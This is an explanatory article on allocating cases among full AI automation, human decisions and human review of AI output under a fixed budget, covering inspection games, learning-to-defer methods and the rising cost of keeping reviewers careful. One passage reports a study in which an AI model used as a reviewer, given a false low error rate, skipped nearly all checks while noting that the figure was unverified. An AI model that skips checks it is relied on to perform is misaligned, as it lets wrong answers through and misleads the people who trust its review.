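# Allocating decisions between AI systems and human experts under a budget

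## What is the coordinator choosing between, and what does each choice cost?

Insurers, benefits offices and screening clinics decide large numbers of similar cases. An AI system can give them an answer to every case at almost no cost, while their experts have time for only some. Dividing the cases between the two is an old problem in engineering and a newer one in computer science and economics. The coordinator is the person or organisation that decides how to handle each case and pays for it. (Economists who study pay and effort call the same party the principal.)

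Take a benefits office with 1,000 applications to decide in a day. An AI system has processed every file and proposed to grant or refuse. For each application the coordinator has three options:

- **Full automation**: the AI's decision stands and no person looks at the case.
- **Human decision**: an expert decides the case without relying on the AI's output.
- **Human review**: the AI produces an answer and a person checks it, then accepts or corrects it.

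Names for these choices vary. In *Teaming Up with AI*, an overview of economic tools for organising work with AI, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) classify production steps as manual, augmented or automated. In their automated mode, a person still supervises the final outcome, so it is closer to human review than to a decision that nobody checks.

### Prices and error rates

Most of the arithmetic uses three rates. The AI error rate, p, is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong when nobody checks it. The human error rate, h, is the share that the expert gets wrong when deciding alone. The catch rate, q, is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects.

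The letters p and q come from Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a study of how to pay people who check AI output. In their model a wrong answer gets through review only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer then misses it. The error rate after review is therefore

p × (1 − q).

The catch rate depends on the reviewer's effort. Yin and colleagues write it as q(e), where effort e runs from 0 (submit whatever the AI produced) to 1 (catch everything). More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns and at a cost to the reviewer that rises at an increasing rate. The formula p(1 − q) leaves out cases where a reviewer overturns a correct answer, so the true error rate after review is higher wherever that happens.

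The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The coordinator has 1,000 cases and a budget of $3,000. The example treats the AI's running cost as zero. An expert charges $10 a case and has an error rate, h, of 4%. Review costs about $5 a case, but the amount varies because a careful check takes longer than a glance. If pay tracks time, a review takes roughly half as long as a fresh decision. The AI's error rate, p, is the figure most likely to change from year to year, so the example lets it vary, starting with p = 10%.

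| Mode | Cost per case | Error rate | All 1,000 cases at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | $0 | p | $0, 100 errors |
| Human decision | $10 | h | $10,000, 40 errors |
| Human review | about $5 | p(1 − q) | about $5,000; 40 errors if q = 60%, 20 if q = 80% |

Deciding all 1,000 applications by hand would cost $10,000, and reviewing them all would cost $5,000. The $3,000 budget covers 300 human decisions, 600 reviews, or some mixture, so the coordinator must choose at least 400 applications to go out without a person looking at them.

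The example simplifies by treating every error alike, although wrongly refusing an eligible family may do far more harm than paying an ineligible one. It also treats the AI as free, which is a fair approximation only when each case needs one quick prediction. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that AI is expensive at scale and report that colleagues are spending their research budgets at an alarming rate.

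### Why "is the AI better than the expert?" does not settle it

The AI's relative performance is its accuracy compared with the expert's on the same cases. The coordinator could measure it and give the work to whichever errs less, which is the expert at p = 10% and would be the AI at p = 3%. But the coordinator can't decide how to spend $3,000 from that comparison alone.

An average error rate hides differences between cases. Suppose 800 of the applications are routine and the AI errs on 2.5% of them, while the other 200 are unusual and it errs on 40%. That makes 20 errors plus 80, the same 100 as before. If the coordinator sends only the unusual applications to the expert, who still errs on 4%, the expert makes 8 errors and the AI makes 20, for a total of 28. The expert charges $2,000. If the expert decided every case, they would make 40 errors and charge $10,000, so splitting the cases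 is both cheaper and more accurate, even though the AI is much less accurate than the expert on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, found a similar gain in medical imaging, where splitting cases between an algorithm and doctors led to fewer errors than either made alone.

The invented figures may make the idea look better than it is, because they assume that the coordinator can tell unusual files from routine ones in advance and that unusual files are no harder for the expert. The second assumption can be badly wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that screens for melanoma and is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even less accurate on those patients, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The coordinator needs to compare the model's and the expert's error rates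 on the same kind of case, because a high error rate for one doesn't show that the other would do better.

Comparing the AI with the expert also ignores review. Review leaves fewer errors than a fresh human decision whenever p(1 − q) is smaller than h, which rearranges to

q > 1 − h/p.

If the expert's error rate h is 4% and the AI's error rate p is 10%, the reviewer has to catch more than 60% of the AI's errors for review to be more accurate than the expert. If p falls to 5%, catching more than 20% is enough. Once the AI is as accurate as the expert, review does no worse than the expert at half the price, even if the reviewer catches nothing, but full automation would then give the same result for free. Compared with full automation, review lowers the error rate by p × q, where q is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. This reduction shrinks as the AI gets better, even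 if the reviewer stays just as careful.

The reviewer may also become less careful as errors become rarer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A reviewer who finds an error in one file in ten has more reason to read closely than one who finds an error in one file in a hundred. The coordinator usually sees the accepted answer but not how closely the reviewer read the file, if at all. Economists call this problem moral hazard, where a worker whose effort nobody can observe puts in less effort than she would if the results were her own.

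### A small game between coordinator and reviewer

If the reviewer's care depends on what she expects the coordinator to do, and the coordinator's policy depends on how careful she is, neither can plan without guessing what the other will do. In game theory, a player is anyone whose choices affect the outcome. A player's best response is the action that serves that player best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, that are all best responses to each other, so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

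Inspection games are the closest existing model. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, traces them to arms-control problems in the 1960s and describes their spread to auditing, including in insurance, and to environmental surveillance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game between an inspector who can make only a few inspections and an inspectee who is tempted to break the rules. A two-by-two version of this game fits the benefits office.

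The numbers are again made up. A reviewer earns $5 for a file. Reading it properly costs her $1 worth of effort, and clicking "accept" without reading it costs her nothing. The coordinator can spot-check the review for $2, which always reveals whether she read the file. If she did not, the coordinator withholds her $5 and spends it on a second review. If she did not read the file and nobody spot-checks it, uncaught errors cost the coordinator $8 on average. Each cell below gives the coordinator's result first, then the reviewer's. The coordinator's result is measured relative to the case where the reviewer reads the file and the coordinator does not spot-check it.

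| | Reviewer reads | Reviewer clicks "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator spot-checks | −$2, $4 | −$2, $0 |
| Coordinator does not | $0, $4 | −$8, $5 |

No cell is stable. If the reviewer always reads, the coordinator does best to save the $2 and stop checking. The reviewer then does best to stop reading, which makes checks worthwhile again, and once the coordinator checks, she does best to read. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other's two options equally good. The coordinator checks 20% of files, so clicking "accept" earns the reviewer 80% of $5, or $4, the same as reading. The reviewer skips 25% of files, so not checking costs the coordinator 25% of $8, or $2, the same as a check. On average, the coordinator loses $2 a file.

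The coordinator can do better by going first. In a leader-follower solution, or Stackelberg solution, one player commits to a plan, foreseeing how the other will respond. Suppose the coordinator publicly commits to checking a random 20% of files. The reviewer now earns $4 whether or not she reads them. Von Stengel shows that she still always reads in the only equilibrium, because any increase in the checking rate would make reading the better choice for her. The coordinator's loss drops to 20% of $2, or 40 cents a file, and the reviewer still earns $4. The checking rate is the same as in the Nash equilibrium, so the whole gain comes from the reviewer's change of behaviour.

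However, the reviewer has to believe the commitment. Once the reviewer reads everything, each spot check finds nothing and wastes $2, so a coordinator that is free to stop checking will want to. Von Stengel, building on work by Maschler from 1966, imagines using a roulette wheel with verifiable odds to decide when to inspect. An office with a written audit rule and a random draw is close to that. If a manager instead checks when she has a spare hour, the office is playing the first version of the game and should expect some unread files.

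The toy game simplifies the coordinator's task by assuming that a spot check detects effort directly. In real review work, a careful "accept" and a careless one look identical whenever the AI was right, which is nine files out of ten at p = 10%.

### From function allocation to game models

Engineers were the first to study this question, which they called function allocation. In 1951 a report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. Following the list literally would mean automating whatever machines do better. Critics objected that the list is static and ignores the setting. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with exhausting monitoring and with skills that fade from lack of practice but are still needed for rare, hard cases.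 Parasuraman and colleagues later replaced the choice between human and machine with types and levels of automation, asking how much to automate each function.

Computer scientists came at it from the machine's side. In rejection learning, which goes back to work by Chow, a model may decline to answer when it is unsure, and each refusal carries the same fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues changed one term. In their method, learning to defer, the penalty for passing on a case is the human's own expected loss on that case, so the system's loss is

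(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (human's loss),

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the human is equally reliable on everything. Their experiments used partly synthetic data and simulated decision-makers, some biased and some inconsistent, because real decision records were hard to get. The human in their model is also a fixed black box, whose accuracy on a case does not respond to how good the model is or how often it defers.

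Recent work drops that assumption. In *Who Should Do What?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, a coordinator assigns each task to the AI, the human or a review process, and the human adjusts their effort to the AI's accuracy. The paper models the outcome as a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which one player's actions can also limit the actions available to another. It relies on theorems and numerical experiments, not observations of people at work. Yin and colleagues focus on the cost of keeping a reviewer working. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the worker instead decides whether to hand a task to the AI and whether to verify the result.

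Related work lets the tasks themselves change. In a 2026 model by Demirer and co-authors, summarised by Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, a firm can chain neighbouring steps together and have a person verify only the last one, so one check covers several AI steps. As AI improves, the cheapest way to divide the work may stay the same until AI quality crosses a threshold, then change abruptly.

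## How should a fixed budget be divided if people always work equally hard?

In the spot-check game, the reviewer's care depended on what she expected the coordinator to do. This section assumes instead that experts and reviewers work equally hard on every file, however good the AI is. The coordinator is then the only player left and can divide the budget by ranking cases.

### Choosing the cases that no person sees

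Raghu and colleagues wrote this down as an optimisation problem. The coordinator splits the cases into a set S, which gets no human effort, and a set T, which gets some. For each case x in T, the coordinator chooses an amount of effort k(x), and these amounts can't add up to more than a budget B. The algorithm's error on case x is g(x). The human error is f(x, k), because it depends on both the case and the effort. The coordinator wants to minimise

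(sum of g(x) over S) + (sum of f(x, k(x)) over T).

A unit of effort could be a minute of an expert's time or one doctor's opinion. More effort usually lowers f, but the amount varies by case. A second opinion may help a lot with a blurred scan and hardly at all with a clear one. The formula describes full automation if S contains every case, and work without AI if T does.

An exact solution would require f for every case at every level of effort, which nobody has. Raghu and colleagues therefore give every case in T the same effort. Say the budget would pay for c units on each case if people handled them all. If the coordinator automates a share α, each remaining case gets c/(1 − α) units, so automating half the cases doubles the effort on the rest. The coordinator then scores each case by

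f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x),

which is how much more often people would get it wrong than the algorithm. The algorithm takes the cases with the highest scores until it has its share α. The coordinator repeats this for different values of α and keeps the best.

### Why rank by errors prevented per dollar?

Every case in T costs the same in that scheme, so the coordinator only has to compare errors. When prices differ, the score needs a price in it:

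errors prevented per dollar = (AI's error rate on the case − error rate after human effort) / cost of that effort.

A $10 decision that prevents 0.06 errors on average is a better purchase than a $40 decision that prevents 0.12.

As the melanoma example showed, it isn't enough to send people the cases where the AI is least certain. In an invented example, the AI errs on 30% of handwritten forms and the expert on 28%, while on typed forms the AI errs on 10% and the expert on 4%. Each $10 expert decision therefore prevents an average of 0.02 errors on a handwritten form and 0.06 on a typed one. An office that ranks forms by AI uncertainty would start with the handwritten ones and prevent a third as many errors per dollar as it would if it spent the money on typed ones.

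The AI's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to its errors. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When the models summarised real fund filings, their stated confidence scored 0.52 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The average score across the tasks was somewhat higher. This is a small single-author preprint, but an office could run the same check on its own files.

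The gap between AI and human answers can also be a poor guide to where human effort is needed if the coordinator can correct the AI's answers afterwards. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide human effort within a single case. An AI scores ten aspects of a scientific paper, a person scores only a few of them, and a statistical model combines both to predict the reviewers' overall rating. If the AI's scores are always one point too high, the model can subtract the point without a human score. Human scores are most useful on aspects where they vary in ways that the AI's scores don't track and where that variation helps to predict the rating. With human scores on three aspects, the average prediction error was within 0.013 of the error with human scores on all ten. However, a language model extracted the human scores from existing reviews, and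 Tan and colleagues expect that this made the predictions look more accurate than they would be in live use.

### The diabetic retinopathy study

Raghu and colleagues tested their method on diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina and can cause blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 (no disease) to 5, and patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. The researchers trained a neural network on graded photographs and converted its output into a yes-or-no referral, choosing a cut-off so that the network referred as many patients as the doctors did. They evaluated the network on a smaller set of photographs. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and doctors then discussed it and settled on a final grade, which the study treated as the truth.

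The algorithm had the lower error rate overall, but doctors were more accurate on about 5% of the photographs. A coordinator wouldn't know the final grades in advance, so the researchers trained two more networks to predict where doctors would err and where the algorithm would. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions, automated those that most favored the algorithm, and divided the doctors' grades among the rest. With a budget of one grade per photograph, automating half of them left two grades for each of the others.

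| Who decides | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | about 5.5% |
| Algorithm alone | about 4% |
| Best split between them | about 3.5% |

Replacing the doctors with the algorithm cut error by 1.5 percentage points, and splitting the work between them cut it by another half point. Part of that further gain came from giving doctors the photographs that the algorithm handled badly, and the rest came from using the grades doctors no longer had to give elsewhere as second and third opinions.

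Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, though by less. Ranking by the true difference in error produced much larger gains, but it requires knowing the correct answers. Better predictions of whether the doctors or the algorithm will err could therefore help more than a slightly better diagnostic model.

The study also found that the algorithm made no errors on a large group of photographs, which made up 35% of the set when ranked by uncertainty and 44% when ranked with the two error predictors. Raghu and colleagues multiply g(x) by a penalty if the coordinator considers an algorithm's error worse than a doctor's, but even a large penalty would not justify giving these photographs back to doctors, because the algorithm makes no errors on them.

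The 44% figure is less reliable than the error rates. On a second set of photographs, with noisier grades, the error-free groups were smaller, and ranking by uncertainty gave the larger one. The researchers also measured these groups already knowing the correct answers, whereas an office has to choose its cut-off beforehand. In Ahuja's test, when the models cited sources and stated their confidence, a cut-off chosen with hindsight required people to check 40% of the output, while one set on half the cases and applied to the other half required 49%. The 3.5% error rate may be slightly too low for the same reason, although splitting the work helped over a range of values of α.

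The researchers used grades that doctors had already given, so the triage could not affect how carefully the doctors worked.

### Learning to defer, with and without a budget

Learning to defer uses a similar comparison. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the most accurate rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. To train a system to do this, they treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. They proved that, with enough data, their training objective leads to the best rule. The original objective of Madras and colleagues lacked this guarantee.

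They criticised Raghu and colleagues for training the classifier first and comparing it with the expert afterwards. A simple model can't do well on every case. If the expert already handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, the model should be fitted to the smaller group, but a model trained without taking the expert into account will be fitted to both and may do badly on each.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) prefer separate training because a model that has learned to neglect the cases it expects to pass on will do badly when the experts are away and it has to decide those cases itself. That's a serious drawback for an office whose budget or staffing changes from month to month.

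Mozannar and Sontag's rule decides each case separately and doesn't limit how many the expert receives. Alves and colleagues point out that if one expert is the best at everything, the rule sends her every case. A simple fix is to go down the list of cases and give each one to the best person who still has time. But this can use up the best people's time on cases that others could handle almost as well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ana and Ben each have time for one case. Ana would get either case right 95% of the time, while Ben would get the first right 94% of the time and the second 60%. Going down the list gives Ana the first case and Ben the second, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them gives an average of 1.89.

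Alves and colleagues instead assign a whole batch at once, using a solver that keeps each person within their daily limit. They tested this on fraud alerts from synthetic bank-account applications, using one classifier and nine simulated analysts. The method cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the simple repair in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it was not clearly different from random assignment. The classifier had to take roughly the same number of cases as each analyst, so the test is more about dividing work among people than about how much to automate.

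*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) derives the best policy when each person or model must take a fixed share of the cases. The policy subtracts a constant from each one's accuracy on a case, then assigns the case to whoever has the highest result. This constant, called a shadow price, reflects how scarce that person's or model's capacity is. With one AI and one expert, this means ranking the cases by the expert's advantage over the AI and giving her cases from the top of the list until she reaches her share.

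The method also works when cases arrive one at a time and nobody knows the right charge. The expert's charge rises when she gets a case and falls when she doesn't, so it settles near a level that gives her the intended share of cases. In one test, two classifiers trained on images from different hospitals each took half of the images from a third hospital. Their error rate was about 23%, lower than under random assignment, but a benchmark that had learned each classifier's strengths from the test data reached 16%. The method assumes that the correct answer becomes known after every decision, which rarely happens in a benefits office.

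Other researchers have studied different constraints. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed to train the system. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for passing a case to an expert depends on how busy the experts already are.

### Dividing the $3,000

We can apply the ranking to the benefits office by splitting its 1,000 applications into three groups. The numbers are invented, and the expert's error rate is 4% in every group.

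| Group | Cases | AI error rate | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 1% | 6 | 24 |
| Medium | 250 | 10% | 25 | 10 |
| Hard | 150 | 30% | 45 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.6% | 76 | 40 |

Without review, a $10 human decision prevents 0.26 errors on a hard case and 0.06 on a medium one, but adds 0.03 on an easy one because the expert errs more often than the AI on easy cases. The coordinator therefore sends all 150 hard cases to the expert for $1,500 and spends the other $1,500 on 150 medium cases. The expert makes 12 errors on those 300 cases. The AI makes 10 on the remaining 100 medium cases and 6 on the easy ones, bringing the combined total to 28.

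This plan leaves 12 fewer errors than having the expert decide every case, which the office can't afford. Sending the expert 300 cases picked at random would leave about 65 errors. Mozannar and Sontag's rule would send the expert all 400 medium and hard cases, leaving 22 errors but costing $4,000.

Now add human review at $5 a case, and suppose that reviewers catch half of the AI's errors in every group. The error rate after review is 15% on hard cases, 5% on medium and 0.5% on easy. The coordinator can treat a human decision as two purchases of $5 each: one buys a review, and the other upgrades the review to a human decision. (The expert still costs $10 in total, because an upgraded case doesn't get a separate review.)

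On a medium case, review lowers the error rate from 10% to 5%, so the first $5 prevents 0.05 errors. The upgrade lowers it only from 5% to 4%, so the next $5 prevents 0.01. The same subtraction for each group gives this ranking:

| Purchase | Errors prevented per case | Errors prevented per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review a hard case | 0.15 | 30 |
| Upgrade a hard case to a human decision | 0.11 | 22 |
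| Review a medium case | 0.05 | 10 |
| Upgrade a medium case | 0.01 | 2 |
| Review an easy case | 0.005 | 1 |
| Upgrade an easy case | −0.035 | −7 |

The coordinator works down the list until the money runs out:

1. Reviewing the 150 hard cases costs $750 and lowers the total from 76 errors to 53.5.
2. Upgrading them all costs another $750 and leaves 37.
3. Reviewing the 250 medium cases costs $1,250 and leaves 24.5.
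4. The last $250 upgrades 50 medium cases and leaves 24.

In the final plan, experts decide 150 hard and 50 medium cases, reviewers check 200 medium cases, and the AI decides the 600 easy cases alone. This leaves 24 errors, four fewer than the earlier plan without review. Moving 100 medium cases from experts to review adds one error but frees $500. That money pays for review of the 100 medium cases that nobody checked in the earlier plan, which prevents five errors.

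Buying in $5 steps works here because the first $5 spent on a case always prevents more errors than the next $5. If reviewers caught very little, that would no longer hold, and the coordinator should compare review directly with a $10 human decision. Review prevents more errors per dollar when p × q / 5 is larger than (p − h) / 10, which rearranges to

q > ½ × (1 − h/p).

The catch rate q therefore has to exceed 30% on medium cases and about 43% on hard ones.

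### Reading off the shadow price

In this example, the shadow price is the number of errors that one more dollar would prevent. After spending $3,000, the coordinator would use the next dollar to upgrade medium cases, so the shadow price is 0.002 errors per dollar, or $500 for each error prevented. It falls in steps as the budget grows:

| Budget | What the next dollar buys | Cost of preventing one more error |
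|---|---|---|
| $1,500 to $2,750 | Review of medium cases | $100 |
| $2,750 to $4,000 | Upgrades of medium cases | $500 |
| $4,000 to $7,000 | Review of easy cases | $1,000 |
| Above $7,000 | Nothing useful | – |

At $7,000, 19 errors remain, and spending more on experts would add errors. The office can also use the table to decide whether its budget is the right size. If a wrong decision does $300 of harm, reviewing medium cases is worth the money but upgrading them isn't, so the office should stop at $2,750.

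Staff can also use the shadow price to decide one case at a time without seeing the whole list, much as in Wu and colleagues' rule. They multiply each option's cost by the shadow price, add the result to the option's error rate, and choose the lowest total. At 0.002 errors per dollar, this adds 1 percentage point for a $5 review and 2 for a $10 expert decision. For a hard case, the totals are 30% for the AI, 16% for review and 6% for the expert, so the expert decides. For an easy case, the AI has the lowest total, at 1%. For a medium case, review and the expert tie at 6%, so the plan splits that group between them.

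### The assumption behind the result

Review improves the plan only because reviewers catch half of the AI's errors in every group, however rare those errors are. If they caught only 30% of the errors in the 200 medium cases, the plan would leave 28 errors, the same as with no review. If they caught 10%, it would leave 32.

The plan depends on this assumption even more as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rates fall by half in every group. Review then leaves errors in 2.5% of medium cases, compared with 4% for the expert, so the coordinator moves all 250 medium cases to review and has money left to review 50 easy ones. The calculation gives about 15 remaining errors, but it assumes that the reviewer reads every file as closely as before, even though she now finds an error in one medium file in 40 instead of one in 20.

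## Why do reviewers check less as the AI improves, and what does it cost to prevent that?

When the AI makes fewer errors, a reviewer gains less from reading a file closely, unless her pay makes up the difference. Yin and colleagues give a formula for her best response, which also shows why the obvious remedy, paying more for correct answers, becomes very expensive as the AI improves.

### The reviewer's best response

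The reviewer chooses her effort e before she knows whether the AI got the file right. Suppose the coordinator pays her R dollars for each correct final answer. The answer is correct unless the AI errs and she misses the error, so her average gain per file is

R × (1 − p × (1 − q(e))) − c(e),

where q(e) is her catch rate and c(e) is what the effort costs her.

With no effort at all she still earns R × (1 − p), because the AI is usually right. Effort adds only R × p × q(e), since reading changes the answer only on files that the AI got wrong. She therefore works harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns:

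R × p × q′(e) = c′(e).

Here q′(e) is how fast the catch rate rises with effort, and c′(e) is how fast the burden on the reviewer rises. The AI error rate p multiplies the reward but not the burden. If p halves, each extra bit of effort earns the reviewer half as much but is just as tiring, so she puts in less effort.

In an invented example, a reviewer earns $5 per correct answer. Catching a fraction q of the AI's errors costs her q²/2 dollars in effort, so catching half costs 12.5 cents and catching 80% costs 32 cents. She can't catch more than 80%, a cap that Yin and colleagues don't impose. Her best choice is q = 5p, up to the cap, where p is the AI's error rate.

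| AI error rate (p) | Catch rate (q) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 25% | 3.75% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

A better AI can thus raise the error rate of reviewed cases at first. If an office replaced an AI that errs in 16% of cases with one that errs in 10%, and kept the same pay scheme, it would issue more wrong decisions. Reviewed cases would not be as accurate as before until the AI's error rate fell to 4%.

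Whether the final error rate rises, and by how much, depends on the shape of the two curves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds less than the one before. The checker in this model takes into account all the time a missed error would use up later. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, while a missed one uses up 600 minutes later. The checker's best plan is to keep looking until only about 0.85% of files would still contain an error. That takes 12 minutes a file at p = 10% and less than one minute at p = 1%. The final error rate is 0.85% in both cases, so an AI that makes a tenth as many errors saves a lot of time but doesn't lower the final error rate. Once p falls below 0.85%, the checker stops looking, and the final error rate falls with p.

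Reviewers' effort falls in both models. To know whether its reviewed files will get worse, stay the same or get better, an office would have to measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes with effort.

### The recruiters who had a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 freelance recruiters to do their usual work. Each screened 44 applications for a software job and was asked to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

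One group worked without AI. The other three received recommendations from an AI whose accuracy differed by group: it was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. The instructions stated how accurate it was. Everyone practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each group with AI is the average for the group without AI plus the estimated difference between the two groups.

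| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a statistically clear difference, though both groups clicked open about the same number of sections. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance, because a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but only at the edge of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time when the AI is better, but only suggestive evidence that they decide worse.

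On its own, the 85% AI would have scored about ten points higher than the recruiters who used it, so the result is also not a reason to buy the weaker AI. The recruiters lost those points by overruling the AI when it was right, an error that the formula p(1 − q) leaves out. Recruiters with the 75% AI also took longer than recruiters with no AI, which free-riding can't explain. Perhaps weighing doubtful advice takes extra time.

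Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a model in which an AI scores each candidate and the recruiter checks further only if the score leaves her unsure enough to make checking worthwhile. A more accurate AI gives more extreme scores, so she checks less often. In this model, decisions are perfect when the AI is uninformative, because she checks every candidate, and also when it is never wrong, but they are worse in between.

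### What the reviewer believes about the AI

In the reviewer's best response, p is the error rate she believes the AI has, which may differ from the true rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge the AI's ability and set their effort accordingly. In Dell'Acqua's model, people who distrust the AI too much decide more accurately because they check cases that others accept without checking. That result follows from his assumption that checking always produces the right answer, but the recruiters in his experiment were far from always right.

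Lijo calculates how much a checker who finds errors by searching loses by overestimating or underestimating the AI. With the figures above and an AI that errs often enough, a checker who thinks the AI is ten times better than it is spends about 12 minutes less on each file but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A checker who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes only 7 minutes.

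Lijo then tested two of the model's predictions, using an AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. It checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Each brief had either no error or one planted error, and the reviewer could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when the chance that a brief contained an error was above 4.5%.

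When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. It checked everything in about half of reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% or more. A partial check would have helped, since a reviewer limited to one lookup still caught about a third of the planted errors.

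In another test the true error rate was 30%, but Lijo told the AI reviewer that it was 3%. The reviewer looked up seven fewer figures on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

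This is a small test by one researcher of one model that was following costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people behave. The result matters for an office that uses one AI to check another, because the reviewing AI may go from reading everything to reading nothing between one version of the first AI and the next, rather than checking gradually less as the first AI improves.

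### What it costs to pay for correct answers

The coordinator can get a human reviewer to check carefully again by paying more. In the invented example, a catch rate of 50% requires R × p = 0.5, so the coordinator must pay $5 per correct answer when p = 10%, $10 when p = 5% and $50 when p = 1%.

Catching half of the errors costs the reviewer 12.5 cents of effort per file, whatever the AI's error rate p. At p = 1% and $50 per correct answer, she would earn an average of $49.50 a file by accepting every answer and $49.75 by catching half of the errors. Nearly all of the money therefore rewards her for answers that the AI got right without her. The cost of each prevented error also rises faster than her pay. At p = 10%, 100 reviews cost about $500 and prevent five errors, or $100 per error. At p = 1%, they cost about $5,000 and prevent half an error, or $10,000 per error.

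Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. They showed that when reviewers are paid for accuracy, the payment needed to keep them working rises in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may then rationally limit or delay its use of advanced AI, let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even when people and AI working together would give the best outcome. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment projects. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so she earns more above the cost of her effort.

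The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others over AI that is equally reliable on all of them. The benefits office illustrates the reason. Its AI errs on 30% of hard files, 10% of medium ones and 1% of easy ones. At $5 per correct answer, a reviewer who can tell these groups apart will catch 80%, 50% and 5% of their errors, respectively. The budget plan assumed she would catch half in every group. If she reviewed all 1,000 files, she would catch about 49 of the 76 errors. If she couldn't tell the groups apart, she would treat every file as having the average error rate of 7.6% and would catch about 29 errors, or 38%.

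### Why cleverer accuracy bonuses run into the same problem

Yin and colleagues prove that the cost is not peculiar to a flat sum per correct answer. Their Theorem 3.1 covers any pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, for a reviewer who cares only about her average income. To keep her effort above a given level, her expected pay must be at least

C / p,

where C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. Paying only on a random sample of files doesn't help. If the coordinator verifies one file in ten, each verified answer has to earn ten times as much.

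The proof starts from the reviewer's best response. When p is 1%, even perfect reading raises accuracy by only one percentage point, so the reviewer must be paid a lot for that point. If pay is linear in accuracy, it must rise at the same rate from zero accuracy upward. Since pay can't be negative at zero, it is already very large at 99% accuracy.

Much of this cost comes from the rule against negative pay. A $50 fine for each wrong answer gives the same incentive as a $50 reward for each right one, and at p = 1% it would cost a reviewer with a 50% catch rate only 25 cents a file on average. But few people would take a job that pays $5 a file and fines them $50 for an honest miss.

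Theorem 3.2 extends the result to curved pay schemes, such as a bonus for reaching 99% accuracy. It covers any rule that depends only on which answers are correct and never pays less for more of them. It also covers tests on files with known answers, as long as the AI performs on those files as it does on the rest, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. (Two reviewers who both click "accept" always agree.) Expected pay must now be at least

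μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p)),

where μ measures how much the reviewer values a sum of money and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into dollars. For someone who values every dollar equally, the bound is just C × log(1/p).

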